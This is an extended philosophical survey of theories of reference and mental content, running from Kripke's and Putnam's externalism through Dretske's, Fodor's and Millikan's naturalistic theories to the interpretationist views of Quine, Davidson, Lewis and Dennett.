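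The causal view complicates the distinction between original and derived intentionality. Someone who knows the name "Paris" from a single sentence can refer to the city only because other people have, so his use of the name borrows at least part of its aboutness, somewhat as a guidebook's does. Unlike the guidebook, he intends to follow other people's use, and he has that intention whether or not anyone interprets him. If Kripke is right, people borrow the reference of most of the names they know, so borrowing alone can't be what separates a person from a guidebook.

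Kripke says he is offering a better picture than the description theory's, not a finished theory, since some causal chains don't preserve reference. A chain may lead from "Santa Claus" to a historical saint, but children who use the name today are probably not talking about him. Kripke also describes a teacher who tells his class that George Smith squared the circle. The teacher's neighbor has that name, but the teacher used it only because it was the first that came to mind. Kripke isn't sure that the pupils now have a false belief about the neighbor, even though a chain leads back to him.

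### An ant, two planets and two trees

Hilary Putnam used several cases to argue that what is in a speaker's head doesn't settle what she refers to. In one, an ant crawling over sand leaves a track that happens to look like a drawing of Winston Churchill. Few people would say the ant had represented Churchill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* states the principle Putnam relies on: a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between them.

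The ant case is a good argument against explaining reference by likeness, but it is less clearly an argument for the causal principle, because the ant also has no intention of drawing anyone. A clearer case is an artist on a distant planet who draws an imaginary face that happens to look exactly like Churchill's. The artist intends to draw a man and has the mental abilities needed to do so, but he still hasn't drawn Churchill, and all he seems to lack is a connection with him.

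Putnam calls the planet where Oscar's duplicate lives Twin Earth, and the water-like liquid in its lakes XYZ. Oscar's case extends the argument from names to words for kinds of stuff. It also keeps everything in the two speakers' heads the same, whereas the Gödel and Schmidt case involves one speaker with a false belief about one of two men on Earth. Neither Oscar nor his twin knows any chemistry, so neither has a belief that could make "water" refer to one liquid instead of the other.

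One could object that in 1750 "water" applied to both liquids and that chemists later narrowed its meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen call this "obviously wrong", because scientists discovered what water was rather than giving the word a new meaning. They are probably right about the history, but they assume that speakers in 1750 already intended "water" to name a kind of stuff with a hidden nature. Anyone who meant only whatever is clear, drinkable and found in lakes would have been right to call both liquids water. Putnam's argument therefore depends partly on what speakers intended, as Kripke's does.

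Many people know that elms and beeches are trees but believe nothing about elms that distinguishes them from beeches. Yet if such a person points to an elm and says "That's a beech", she is wrong. Putnam explains this by deference, which is using a word to mean whatever one's community, or its experts, mean by it. So what a speaker's words refer to depends on what other people know now, and not only on who named what in the past.

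### From words to thoughts

All these cases are about words, and in his 1975 paper Putnam treats Oscar and his twin as being in the same psychological state. Extending the conclusion to thoughts requires a premise about how words express them. When Oscar sincerely says "Water is wet", he says what he thinks. If his sentence is true only if H<sub>2</sub>O is wet, it is natural to suppose that the same holds for his thought. His twin's thought is then true only if XYZ is wet. Since content determines what would make a thought true, their thoughts have different contents. An opponent can accept everything Putnam says about the word "water" and still deny that Oscar's sentence and his thought have the same truth conditions.

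Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that what a person thinks can depend on how other people use words. In his example, a patient who has had arthritis for years correctly believes that he has it in his wrists and ankles, then tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge then imagines a different community, in which the same man has the same body, feelings and history, but doctors and everyone else use "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including the one in his thigh. There the man would be right. But according to Burge he wouldn't be thinking about arthritis, because nobody in his community has a word for that disease and he couldn't have picked up the concept any other way. So the man would have different beliefs because other people used the word differently, even though nothing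 inside him or in his physical surroundings had changed.

Burge's case also applies to far more words than Putnam's, because people only partly understand many words that are neither names nor words for natural kinds. A critic can reply that the patient has a private concept that covers both joints and thighs, correctly believes that the complaint it covers has spread, and is wrong only in thinking that "arthritis" is the English word for it. But when his doctor corrects him, the patient says that he was wrong about his thigh, not that he had meant something else. This counts in Burge's favor, although a critic can still doubt that the way we ordinarily report people's beliefs is a reliable guide to what is in their minds.

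If the contents of thoughts depend on surroundings, it seems that people might have to investigate their surroundings to find out what they think. Brueckner and Ebbs, who wrote a book together on this problem, disagree about it. Brueckner holds that in some contexts we can coherently worry that we lack even minimal knowledge of our own thoughts. Ebbs replies that the possibilities behind the worry only seem to make sense. *Brains in a Vat* argues that Putnam's account, together with some of his other assumptions, implies that we can't know what we mean or think, and that the change needed to avoid this result undermines his argument for the account. Externalists can answer that Oscar uses the same concept when he thinks about water and when he thinks about that thought, so whatever fixes the content of one fixes the content of the other, and he can't be wrong about what he is thinking. But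 this doesn't tell him how his thoughts differ from his twin's.

### What internalists concede

Searle accepted that Oscar and his twin refer to different liquids but denied that this took meaning out of the head. He held that Oscar's concept of water includes a description of where his experiences come from, roughly "the stuff causing my experiences of a clear drinkable liquid". His twin's concept includes the same description, but "my" then refers to the twin, whose experiences have a different cause. The content therefore includes the causal link that Putnam thought it lacked. Other philosophers add the word "actual" to the description to deal with Kripke's point about what might have been. Oscar's concept then refers to the stuff that really causes his experiences, even when he thinks about situations in which something else would have caused them.

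Searle's proposal works best for things that people have experienced. The one-sentence reader has only read about Paris, so his concept of it would need a description such as "whatever lies at the start of the chain of uses that led to mine". Paris fits this description if Kripke is right. Robert Nozick pointed out to Kripke that any correct theory of reference that doesn't itself mention reference would supply a description that the referent fits. But people referred to cities long before anyone thought of a causal theory of names, so they probably didn't have this description in mind. Searle could say that they had it implicitly. But the chain would still exist, and it isn't clear what the implicit description would add.

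Something inside the thinker seems necessary to explain the difference between "Lutetia" and "Paris". Both names lead back to the same town, but a reader of Caesar can believe that Lutetia burned without believing that Paris did. A causal theorist can point out that two different chains connect the reader with the town, but the reader knows nothing about these chains, so they don't explain why he can reasonably believe one thing and not the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* adds that if concepts don't describe their objects in any way, it is a mystery how people can reflect on what they are thinking about and say something about it.

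Many internalists therefore distinguish two kinds of content. Wide content depends on a thinker's surroundings and history, while exact duplicates share narrow content wherever they are. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice and her twin on another planet have exactly the same experiences, and each has a brother called Bob. When each thinks "Bob is happy", the wide contents differ because the thoughts are about different men. A simple way to state the narrow content they share is as a rule that takes a context *C* and a possible situation *W*:

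*f*(*C*, *W*) = true if and only if the person who bears the name "Bob" in *C* is happy in *W*.

Applied to each thinker's context, the rule makes the truth of Alice's thought depend on her own brother and the truth of her twin's thought depend on the twin's brother. The encyclopedia calls this version oversimplified. The rule also makes the narrow content partly about a name, which is odd because Alice seems to be thinking about her brother, not about what anyone calls him.

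Even Horgan and Tienson (2002) concede a lot to Kripke and Putnam. They imagine three thinkers whose thoughts feel the same and who would all say that they were thinking of Bill Clinton. One lives on Earth and is thinking of him. Another lives on Twin Earth and is thinking of someone else. An evil demon deceives the third about everything, and Horgan and Tienson say that this thinker's thoughts "are not about anyone". Referring to a thing, in thought as well as in speech, requires "appropriate relations to that thing". By the same reasoning, the Paris resident is thinking of Paris, but a bodiless duplicate with all her experiences only has thoughts that purport to be about a city. Horgan and Tienson warn in a note against conflating directedness with reference, since philosophers use "about" for both.

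So they agree with externalists that experience doesn't determine which particular city a thought refers to, but they think it determines what *could* be the referent. Thinking of Clinton involves presupposing that there is a person of a certain sort, and the thought refers to whoever satisfies that presupposition, or comes close enough. They therefore regard narrow content as the more fundamental kind.

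This raises the Gödel problem again. If a speaker's presuppositions about Gödel include little except that he proved a theorem, then Schmidt satisfies them. To pick out Gödel, the presuppositions would have to mention how the speaker is connected with him, and then Horgan and Tienson would face the same doubt as Searle about whether ordinary speakers presuppose any such thing. Farkas thinks that they and Loar, who takes a similar view, should never have made the concession. She argues that content determined by experience is all that a theory of aboutness needs. Loar himself, in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, says that ways of conceiving of things seem to be in the head and to have their aboutness essentially, but he also finds the externalist arguments to the contrary "fairly compelling".

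### How Madagascar moved

In 1973 Gareth Evans raised a difficulty for the simple causal-chain view that doesn't depend on any claim about narrow content. "Madagascar" derives from a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report that came from sailors and took the name to be that of the island off the coast. He meant to use the name as his informants did, and the people who learned it from him meant to use it as he did. If a baptism and a series of such intentions were enough to fix reference, "Madagascar" would still refer to part of the mainland, but it refers to the island. Its reference changed without anyone deciding to change it, unlike that of "Napoleon", which the aardvark's owner deliberately gave a new use.

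Kripke later suggested that a speaker's present intention to refer to the island can override the intention to keep the name's old reference. This gives the right answer for Madagascar, but a speaker who confuses two people often has both intentions, and Kripke's suggestion doesn't settle which one determines the reference. Evans proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information that speakers associate with it. Almost everything people now associate with "Madagascar" comes from the island, so they refer to the island even though the name came from elsewhere. Reference still depends on causes in Evans's proposal, but those causes have to connect what is named with what people believe, and the original naming matters much less.

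Both proposals rely on speakers who already have intentions or beliefs. So does Kripke's original account, which he says "takes the notion of intending to use the same reference as a given". If a man knows the name "Paris" from a single sentence and intends to use it as the writer of that sentence did, his intention is already about a word and about what somebody meant by it. The same is true at the start of the chain. When someone by the Seine pointed and said the name, she was pointing at a river, an island, some houses and the people in them. What she had in mind must have been part of what made the name refer to the town.

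Kripke never claimed to do without notions like intention, and he doubted that anyone could analyze reference in terms that don't already involve it. His account explains how reference spreads among people who can already think about things. A theory of how people can think about anything in the first place has to start from something other than intentions, and the usual candidates are information and biological function.

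## The view that information and biological function fix what a state is about

Tree rings indicate a tree's age, and smoke indicates fire, whether or not anyone notices. Philosophers who want to explain thought without assuming it start from relations like these. They hope to show that a brain state is about something because of what it is connected to or what it does for the organism. If they succeed, the state's aboutness will be original but not intrinsic, because a duplicate of the organism with other connections or another history could differ in what it thinks about.

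A theory of this kind can't explain content in terms of intentions, as Grice's and Kripke's accounts do, or in terms of beliefs, meanings or interpreters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, if such a theory is right, a purely physical system can have content that nobody gave it, and anyone who built a genuinely thinking computer would have to arrange its parts so that some of them had this kind of content.

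### What a gas gauge tells a driver

The philosopher Fred Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines information in terms of probability. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. A car's gauge carries the information that there is gas in the tank if, given the reading, the probability that there is some gas is 1. Without the reading, the probability must be below 1, because a driver who already knew there was gas would learn nothing from the gauge. Dretske later had to remove *k* when he built a theory of content on this definition, because knowledge is already about something.

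Requiring a probability of 1 avoids two problems that a lower threshold, such as 0.9, would create. A signal might make it 0.91 probable that a ball is red and 0.91 probable that it is heavy. If the two are independent, the probability that the ball is both is only about 0.83, so the signal would carry each piece of information but not the two together. Information could also disappear along a chain of signals even though every link met the threshold. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, accepts both results. He says that copies of copies do get worse, and that physicists learn a good deal from Geiger counters even though no real one catches every particle. Dretske answers that we assess a signal against conditions we treat as fixed, for example that the spring in the gauge hasn't broken. He admits that what we treat as fixed is partly a practical matter, which is awkward for a theory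 that is meant to leave interpreters out.

### A cow in poor light

Information in Dretske's sense can't be false. A gauge that sticks at "half full" when the tank is empty doesn't carry the information that the tank is half full. But beliefs can be false, so what a person believes can't simply be the information her brain state carries.

The same problem arises for any theory on which a state means whatever causes it. Suppose that horses cause a certain type of brain state, HORSE, and that a cow seen on a dark evening causes it too. The person who sees the cow seems to have mistaken it for a horse. But if HORSE means whatever causes it, it means "horse or cow in poor light", and her thought is true. The cause of any apparent mistake becomes part of what the state means, so the state can never be mistaken. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the state's meaning.

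An obvious fix is to count only what causes HORSE in good light and at a sensible distance, but this doesn't explain why HORSE means the animal and not the pattern of light on the retina through which the animal causes the state. Fodor also asked why a state that means "horse" in good light couldn't mean "horse or cow" in bad light. Replying that the meaning stays the same doesn't help, because the theory was supposed to explain what the meaning is.

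Dretske's own solution in 1983 appealed to learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals, and corrects her until a state in her head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. The state thereby acquires the function of responding to that information. If she later sees an airplane and says "bird", the state has failed to perform its function, and she has a false belief. Fodor objected that if the airplane had flown past just before the lessons ended, she would have called it a bird then too, so perhaps she had learned "bird or airplane". Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected her. But a teacher corrects what she takes to be mistakes, so the account would then depend on the teacher's own thoughts about birds.

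### Laws that depend on other laws

Fodor looked for a difference between the horse's power to cause HORSE and the cow's. His answer was that one depends on the other. Cows in poor light cause HORSE only because horses do, whereas horses would go on causing it if people's night vision improved and cows no longer fooled anyone. He called this asymmetric dependence. On his theory HORSE means horse if:

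1. it is a law that horses cause HORSE;
2. if anything else causes HORSE, the law by which it does so depends on the law about horses, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at the present time and isn't just a matter of how the laws came about.

The last condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but this doesn't make salivation mean food.

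The theory separates errors from correct uses without relying on teachers, ideal conditions or evolution. It also explains why a question about horses can make someone think of horses when none are around. But Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa point out that a well-placed electrode could presumably trigger the neurons involved in thinking of horses, whether or not horses could. If so, the second condition fails for almost any brain state.

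Critics also ask why such a dependence would exist. The natural explanation is that HORSE means horse and people mistake cows for horses. Fodor cannot use that explanation, because he wants to derive the meaning from the dependence. He could treat the dependence as a basic fact about brains, but it would be a surprising one.

The standard example in this debate is a frog, which darts its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Most of these are flies, but suppose that a pellet from an air gun triggers the same state in the frog's brain. The pellet does not seem to do this only because flies do. If flies became large and pale, they would no longer trigger the state, but pellets still would. Both seem to trigger it because of a law about small, dark, moving things, so on this theory that is what the state would mean, and a frog that swallowed a pellet would have made no mistake.

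It is also unclear whether the regress stops there. If small dark things began to look different, the old pattern of light on the retina would still trigger the state, which suggests that the state means the pattern. In people, many different patterns trigger the concept HORSE and none is essential, but this makes it hard to find one law on which all the others depend. In *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, Adams and Aizawa (1997) dispute both of Fodor's reasons for thinking that his theory escapes this difficulty.

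### What the frog needs there to be

Ruth Millikan's theory begins with biological function. A damaged pineal gland may be unable to secrete melatonin, but secreting melatonin is still its function. According to Millikan and many others, a thing's function is roughly what earlier things of the same type did that led natural selection to preserve the type. Functions in this sense require no designer. Theories that explain content through such functions are called teleosemantic, and their proponents hope to explain false belief as a kind of biological failure.

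On Millikan's account, one system produces a representation and another uses it, and the two have evolved or learned to cooperate. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger at that place and time, and otherwise wasted energy. The content of the splash is therefore that there is danger here now. In general, a representation's content is the condition that must hold for the system using it to perform its function in the way that explains why such systems survived.

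A set of signals can follow a more detailed rule. In the honeybee's dance, the length and direction of one part of the movement correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. If the dance changes, so does the place where the nectar must be for the other bees to find it.

Millikan's theory doesn't require the probability of 1 that Dretske's does. A beaver's splash would still mean danger even if beavers splashed at shadows most of the time, as long as diving in response had saved enough lives when the danger was real.

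In the frog, the visual system produces the signal and the tongue-darting mechanism uses it. The mechanism's function is to feed the frog, and in the past it did so only when food was in front of the frog. So the signal means that frog food is there, not that a certain pattern of light is present, because the light doesn't feed the frog. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

### Fly, food or moving speck

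Fodor objected that natural selection can't favor one of these contents over another. In a pond where all and only the small, dark, moving things are flies, a frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small, dark, moving things, and it eats equally well whichever way we describe its target. If the content depends on how we choose to describe the function, then we haven't explained the content without an interpreter.

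Millikan can answer that food, not darkness or movement, kept the frog's ancestors alive. But an infected fly wouldn't have helped them, nor would a healthy one with a hungry crow nearby, so the same reasoning seems to imply that the signal means "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replies that the signal could mean that only if the visual system picked up information about infections and crows, which it doesn't. It isn't obvious that this reply justifies the simpler content, "food". If most flies are healthy and crows are rare, a moving speck is nearly as good a sign of safe food as it is of food.

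Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu illustrates an objection to Millikan's view. The kimu are imaginary color-blind animals. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red, and they enjoy being in it. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to see the red of the sunrise, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it helps them escape. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "fewer snorf this way", and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Yet if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, these kimu would run happily towards it. Millikan accepts what her theory implies about the kimu. She distinguishes what a state represents from what triggers it, and asks how else an animal could represent food as nourishing, since nobody can see nourishment.

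Karen Neander answers the frog problem by starting from the visual system instead. Selection can favor a system for responding to something only if the system can respond to it. A frog's eyes respond to size, darkness and motion, but not to nutritional value or to whether an insect is a fly. Neander concludes that the signal means there is something small, dark and moving. The eyes also respond to the pattern of light, but she argues that the signal doesn't mean that pattern, because selection favored responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the reverse.

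On Neander's view, as on Fodor's, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet is therefore not making an error. Some people find this hard to believe, but her theory does allow for error in a frog with a damaged thalamus, a part of the brain that relays sensory signals. Such a frog will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. Neander also argues that the contents she assigns are the ones vision scientists need, because in mainstream theories the brain represents a thing's visible surface before less obvious properties, such as whether it is edible.

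Millikan and Neander each have a way to settle what the frog's signal means, but they reach different answers from the same biological facts. Nicholas Agar combines the two answers into "small, dark, moving frog food", and Manolo Martínez arrives at something like "fly". Dennett found no deeper fact about what his coin machine's state meant in Panama, and he accepts that there may be none about the frog's signal either. Karl Bergman agrees that the signal's meaning is indeterminate, but he compares this to ordinary vagueness and argues that human beliefs needn't be indeterminate too.

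If it does spread, it threatens the whole approach. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, says the problem has done much to persuade philosophers that the project might be "doomed to failure". Frances Egan, commenting on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, doubts that any informational or biological theory determines content as finely as we assume thoughts require. She says that whatever relation connects a person's thought to cows also connects it to cow stages, the brief slices that make up a cow's life.

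Tyler Burge instead objects that these theories find representation in far too many places. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down to water with little oxygen, which suits them. A bar magnet held above them can lead them up to their deaths. One could say that the bacteria have misrepresented where the safe water is, but Burge thinks such descriptions explain nothing about bacteria or plants that biology couldn't explain without them. Millikan's theory arguably finds representations in every living thing, and some of its defenders accept this. Others, such as Peter Schulte, would restrict representation to organisms that can keep track of a thing's real size, shape or color while its effect on their senses changes.

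### How a brain can come to be about Paris

Humans did not evolve a state for detecting Paris, so natural selection cannot directly explain how a thought can be about Paris. Most defenders of the theory say that natural selection supplies mechanisms for learning, which then give functions to states that were not themselves selected for. Millikan draws a comparison with an octopus, which can change the pattern on its skin to suit its surroundings. On a seabed unlike any that its ancestors saw, it may produce a pattern that no octopus has ever had. The new pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus there, because the mechanism that produces its patterns has the function of hiding it.

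In the same way, a mechanism that evolved for recognizing faces can acquire the function of recognizing one particular woman. If people also have evolved ways of learning to recognize places, a state in the Paris resident's brain can acquire the function of keeping track of Paris. Other versions of the theory treat learning itself as a selection process. A reward strengthens some connections in the brain and leaves others to fade, much as natural selection does with inherited traits. If that is enough to create functions, training a neural network might create them too.

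David Papineau's version shows how learned states could combine. A desire's content is the effect that selection or learning favored it for producing. A belief's content is, roughly, the condition that guarantees that acting on it will satisfy the desire. Suppose the resident wants to reach the river and turns left. Her action will succeed if the river is on the left, so that is what she believes. People rarely act on a single belief, so Papineau compares different sets of beliefs to find what each belief contributes. Some desires seem too odd to have a history of selection or learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) gives the example of wanting to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. Papineau could reply that the concepts in this desire got their contents in more ordinary thoughts, and that people can recombine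 them freely.

The man who has read one sentence about Paris cannot recognize the city, so his case needs another explanation. Millikan's account applies to sentences as well as to tail splashes, with writers as producers and readers as users. If people keep passing on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of France" because it helps readers when Paris is in fact the capital, then the sentence has that content for him too. This would also supply an explanation that Kripke's account lacked, of why a chain of speakers preserves reference, without taking anyone's intentions for granted.

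Fodor's theory has more difficulty explaining thoughts about Paris. It relies on laws of nature, which connect properties, such as being a horse, with other properties. Paris is a particular city, not a property, so there is no law of nature about it.

These explanations are still sketches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problem of sophisticated concepts the most serious objection to teleosemantics, and says no naturalistic theory yet makes clear how people think about democracy, quarks or even carburetors. Quarks are especially difficult because they are everywhere, so their presence can't explain why some ancestors survived and others didn't.

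### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, particles come together to form an exact physical replica of him. The replica talks about philosophy, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But it has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions come from history, its heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood, and its brain states aren't about philosophy or anything else.

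Most people find this very hard to believe. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* expresses the reaction with Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice*: "If you tickle him, does he not laugh?" Kripke's account already implies that Swampman's word "Paris" doesn't refer to Paris, since no chain of uses connects his word to the city, and this is fairly easy to accept. But it seems incredible that he could look straight at a tree and not perceive it.

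Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman has no thoughts. Neander attributes the contrary intuition to habit. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye has a history of selection behind it, so people assume that intricate things have functions, and in Swampman's case they are wrong. Both also compare thoughts with water. People in 1700 could imagine water that wasn't H<sub>2</sub>O, but what they imagined was impossible, because water is H<sub>2</sub>O. If having a thought depends on history, a thinking Swampman is impossible in the same way. Some biological categories do depend on history. For example, an exact copy of someone's daughter, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be that person's offspring. But the comparison with water only shows that their view is coherent. People accepted that water is H<sub>2</sub>O because of evidence from chemistry, and the evidence for a historical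 account of thought is much weaker.

Consciousness makes the conclusion harder to accept. Many philosophers think that exact physical duplicates must have the same experiences. If Swampman experiences red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that state has content. Dretske avoids this problem by denying that duplicates must share experiences. Neander and Papineau allow that Swampman might be conscious but deny that conscious states must be about something. Anyone who accepts Horgan and Tienson's claims about experience will reject both answers and take Swampman to refute the theory.

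Papineau has also argued that even a Swampman that could think would not refute the theory, since it is only a theory of what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no swampmen. Schulte replies that this gives up the theory's original aim, because if something could think without having any selected functions, then such functions aren't what thinking consists in.

Another response is to define function without reference to history. Bence Nanay proposes that a part of an organism has a function if performing it *would* help the organism survive and reproduce. Swampman's heart and brain then have functions from the start. But critics have attacked this account heavily, and it still has to explain how a damaged organ can have a function it can no longer perform. The main attraction of the historical account was that it could explain this.

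### Contents that match nothing

Mistaking a cow for a horse in poor light was an exception to a pattern of correct sightings. Angela Mendelovici asks about states that are wrong in the same way every time. Suppose that people represent stones as heavy in themselves, although nothing is, because weight depends on gravity. Someone who does so may reasonably infer that a stone would be just as hard to lift on the moon. To explain her mistake, we need to say that her state means "intrinsically heavy". But nothing has that property, so no stone could have caused the state by having it, and no ancestor could have benefited from detecting it. On a theory based on such connections, the state must instead mean some property that stones do have, such as being hard to lift on Earth. Her belief about the stone is then true, and it is unclear why she expects to struggle with it on the moon.

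As Adams and Aizawa (2017) point out in *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Mendelovici's objection applies to any theory on which content comes from tracking things in the world, not just to causal theories, and Artiga defended teleosemantics against her in 2013. One possible reply is to divide the content into parts. Nobody has seen a unicorn, but the idea of one could combine the ideas of a horse and a horn, both of which track something. Perhaps "intrinsically heavy" likewise combines "heavy" with "in itself". This is plausible for a physics student's considered opinion but less so for the way a stone feels in the hand, which doesn't seem to have parts of that kind.

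Color may be an actual example. Some philosophers believe that nothing is colored, and that surfaces merely reflect light in ways that make people see them as colored. If they are right, every experience of an apple as red is wrong. A theory on which "red" must track redness seems to imply that redness exists and that these philosophers are mistaken. Mendelovici doesn't claim that they are right, but she thinks that whether apples are red is a question about apples, which a theory of content shouldn't decide in advance.

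## The view that aboutness depends on interpretation

Dretske, Fodor and Millikan tried to explain what makes a single brain state mean what it does, and the frog example shows how hard that is. Interpretationists start from the whole creature. On their view, believing that Paris is crowded consists in being best interpreted as believing it, given one's behavior and situation. The view grew out of a thought experiment about translation.

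### A rabbit runs past

W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and a man says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". Once she thinks she knows his words for "yes" and "no", she can test her guess by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?". He says yes to another rabbit and no to an owl. Quine held that she can have no better evidence than this, because meaning consists only in what people are disposed to say in observable circumstances.

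Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. A second translator who wrote down "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" would therefore get the same answers. Quine concluded that nothing settles what "gavagai" refers to, a thesis known as the inscrutability of reference.

Quine thought the translator couldn't find out whether "gavagai" means a rabbit or a part of one by pointing to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, his reason was that she would first need the right translation of "is the same as". If the man's phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", he will say yes even if he is talking about parts. Gareth Evans and Fodor tried to improve on the test,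 but Christopher Hookway thinks a rival translator could always adjust the rest of his dictionary to fit the answers.

Quine preferred a different argument, about whole theories. Suppose that theories A and B agree about everything observable but disagree about what lies behind it. Two translators who both accept A could match all of the speakers' observation sentences with their own, yet one could attribute A to the speakers and the other B. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never determines a single theory, in physics or linguistics, and nobody infers from this that there are no physical facts. Quine replied that translation is different because it would remain open even after we had settled every physical fact. But this follows only if dispositions to speak are the only physical facts that bear on meaning. Someone who thinks that causal history or biological function matters too can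 agree that speech dispositions leave the translation open, and conclude that the translator needed to consider more facts.

In practice she will write "rabbit", because it would be strange for people to remark on rabbit parts. Quine called this sort of maxim the principle of charity, a name he took from Neil Wilson. It says that a translation is probably wrong if it makes people say too many silly things. For Quine, the principle makes conversation easier but doesn't uncover a hidden fact about what anyone means.

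### One sentence and two unknowns

Donald Davidson gave charity a larger role. The interpreter he describes wants a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence of a language is true, for example that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. Speakers can form endlessly many sentences, so these conditions have to follow from a finite list of what names refer to and what predicates apply to.

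Davidson's interpreter can observe which sentences a speaker holds true, and when. If the speaker holds "Es regnet" true whenever rain is falling nearby, that is evidence about what the sentence means. But people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. The interpreter could work out either one from the other, but at the start she knows neither. She therefore relies on the principle of charity, assuming that the speaker is largely rational and believes roughly what anyone would in his position, so when it rains he probably believes that it is raining. She may still make better sense of him by attributing a false belief, such as that it is raining when he has just seen a garden sprinkler soak the window.

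Suppose that a woman calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong about them. Davidson says that an interpreter may choose either interpretation, as long as the interpreter sticks to it. He compares this to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, a choice that doesn't make temperature unreal. The comparison isn't entirely reassuring, because converting Fahrenheit to Celsius never turns a correct reading into a mistake, whereas switching interpretations changes whether the woman counts as mistaken.

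McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objects to the principle of charity. He argues that if nobody could be interpreted without being found mostly right, traditional doubts about whether there is an external world, or whether other people have minds, could not even arise, which he finds absurd. Davidson disagreed, and thought that the nature of interpretation does show that most of our beliefs are true.

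### Solving for Karl

David Lewis let the interpreter know far more. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we have every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, the state of each particle in him and what he would have done in other circumstances. From these we are to solve for Karl's beliefs and desires as we would express them, for the same beliefs and desires as he would express them, and for the meanings of his sentences. Lewis isn't asking how anyone could find these things out. He wants to know how far the physical facts determine them, and he thinks they do so through principles that belong to common sense:

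- Charity: Karl believes and desires roughly what we would have, given his evidence and upbringing.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, then of everything he could have done, raising it had the highest expected utility by his own lights.
- Truthfulness: he tries to say only what is true in his language, and expects the same of others.
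- Generativity: a finite and reasonably simple set of rules yields the meanings of his sentences.
- Manifestation: unless he has a reason to hide his beliefs, they normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- Triangle: what he believes stays the same whether we put it in his language or ours.

By the principle of charity in this list, if Karl grew up with misleading evidence, we should attribute to him the errors we would have made given the same evidence. Lewis also thinks Davidson relied too heavily on speech. He would rather work out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything Karl does, and only then ask what his sentences mean.

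Lewis later decided that it was a mistake to consider Karl by himself. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983), he compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. One of the calculator's internal states counts as having a certain number in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. If a factory defect means that the state doesn't have its usual effects in one calculator, we still say that the number is in register 17. Similarly, what a state does in most people could make it Karl's belief that he is a fool, even if it does something odd in him. So whether Karl has this belief may depend partly on what goes on in other people, though none of them has to interpret him.

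Lewis conceded that the six principles sometimes conflict, so that several compromises are equally good, as might happen when interpreting the confused desires of a compulsive thief. He also thought it hopeless to deny that the truth conditions of whole sentences leave open the meanings of their parts. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy every principle perfectly and still differ on what Karl believes. If someone proved that they could, he thought, it would show that we hadn't yet found all the principles. This is a statement of faith, which Lewis introduced with the word "credo". It means he must look for a new principle whenever someone produces a rival interpretation that also satisfies the existing ones.

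### Bar codes and beliefs

Daniel Dennett treats interpretation primarily as a way of predicting what something will do. A chess computer's moves can be predicted from the physics of its circuits, or from its design if it works as its makers intended, but neither method is much use to someone playing against it. An opponent does better to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then work out what it ought to do. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purposes, and predicting that it will act accordingly.

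The intentional stance adds nothing to our understanding of a thermostat, because we can already predict what it will do from its design. The stance is more useful with people, because nobody can predict what they will do by tracking their atoms. Stephen Stich objects that people often have bizarre or irrational beliefs that we can't predict by taking the stance. Dennett's defenders reply that we notice irrationality only because most of what people do makes sense.

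If beliefs are whatever this method attributes to people, it is unclear whether they are real or only a convenient fiction. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, looks for a position in between. He compares beliefs to centers of gravity, which are points rather than lumps of matter but belong in good descriptions of real forces. By contrast, "Dennett's lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, has no such use.

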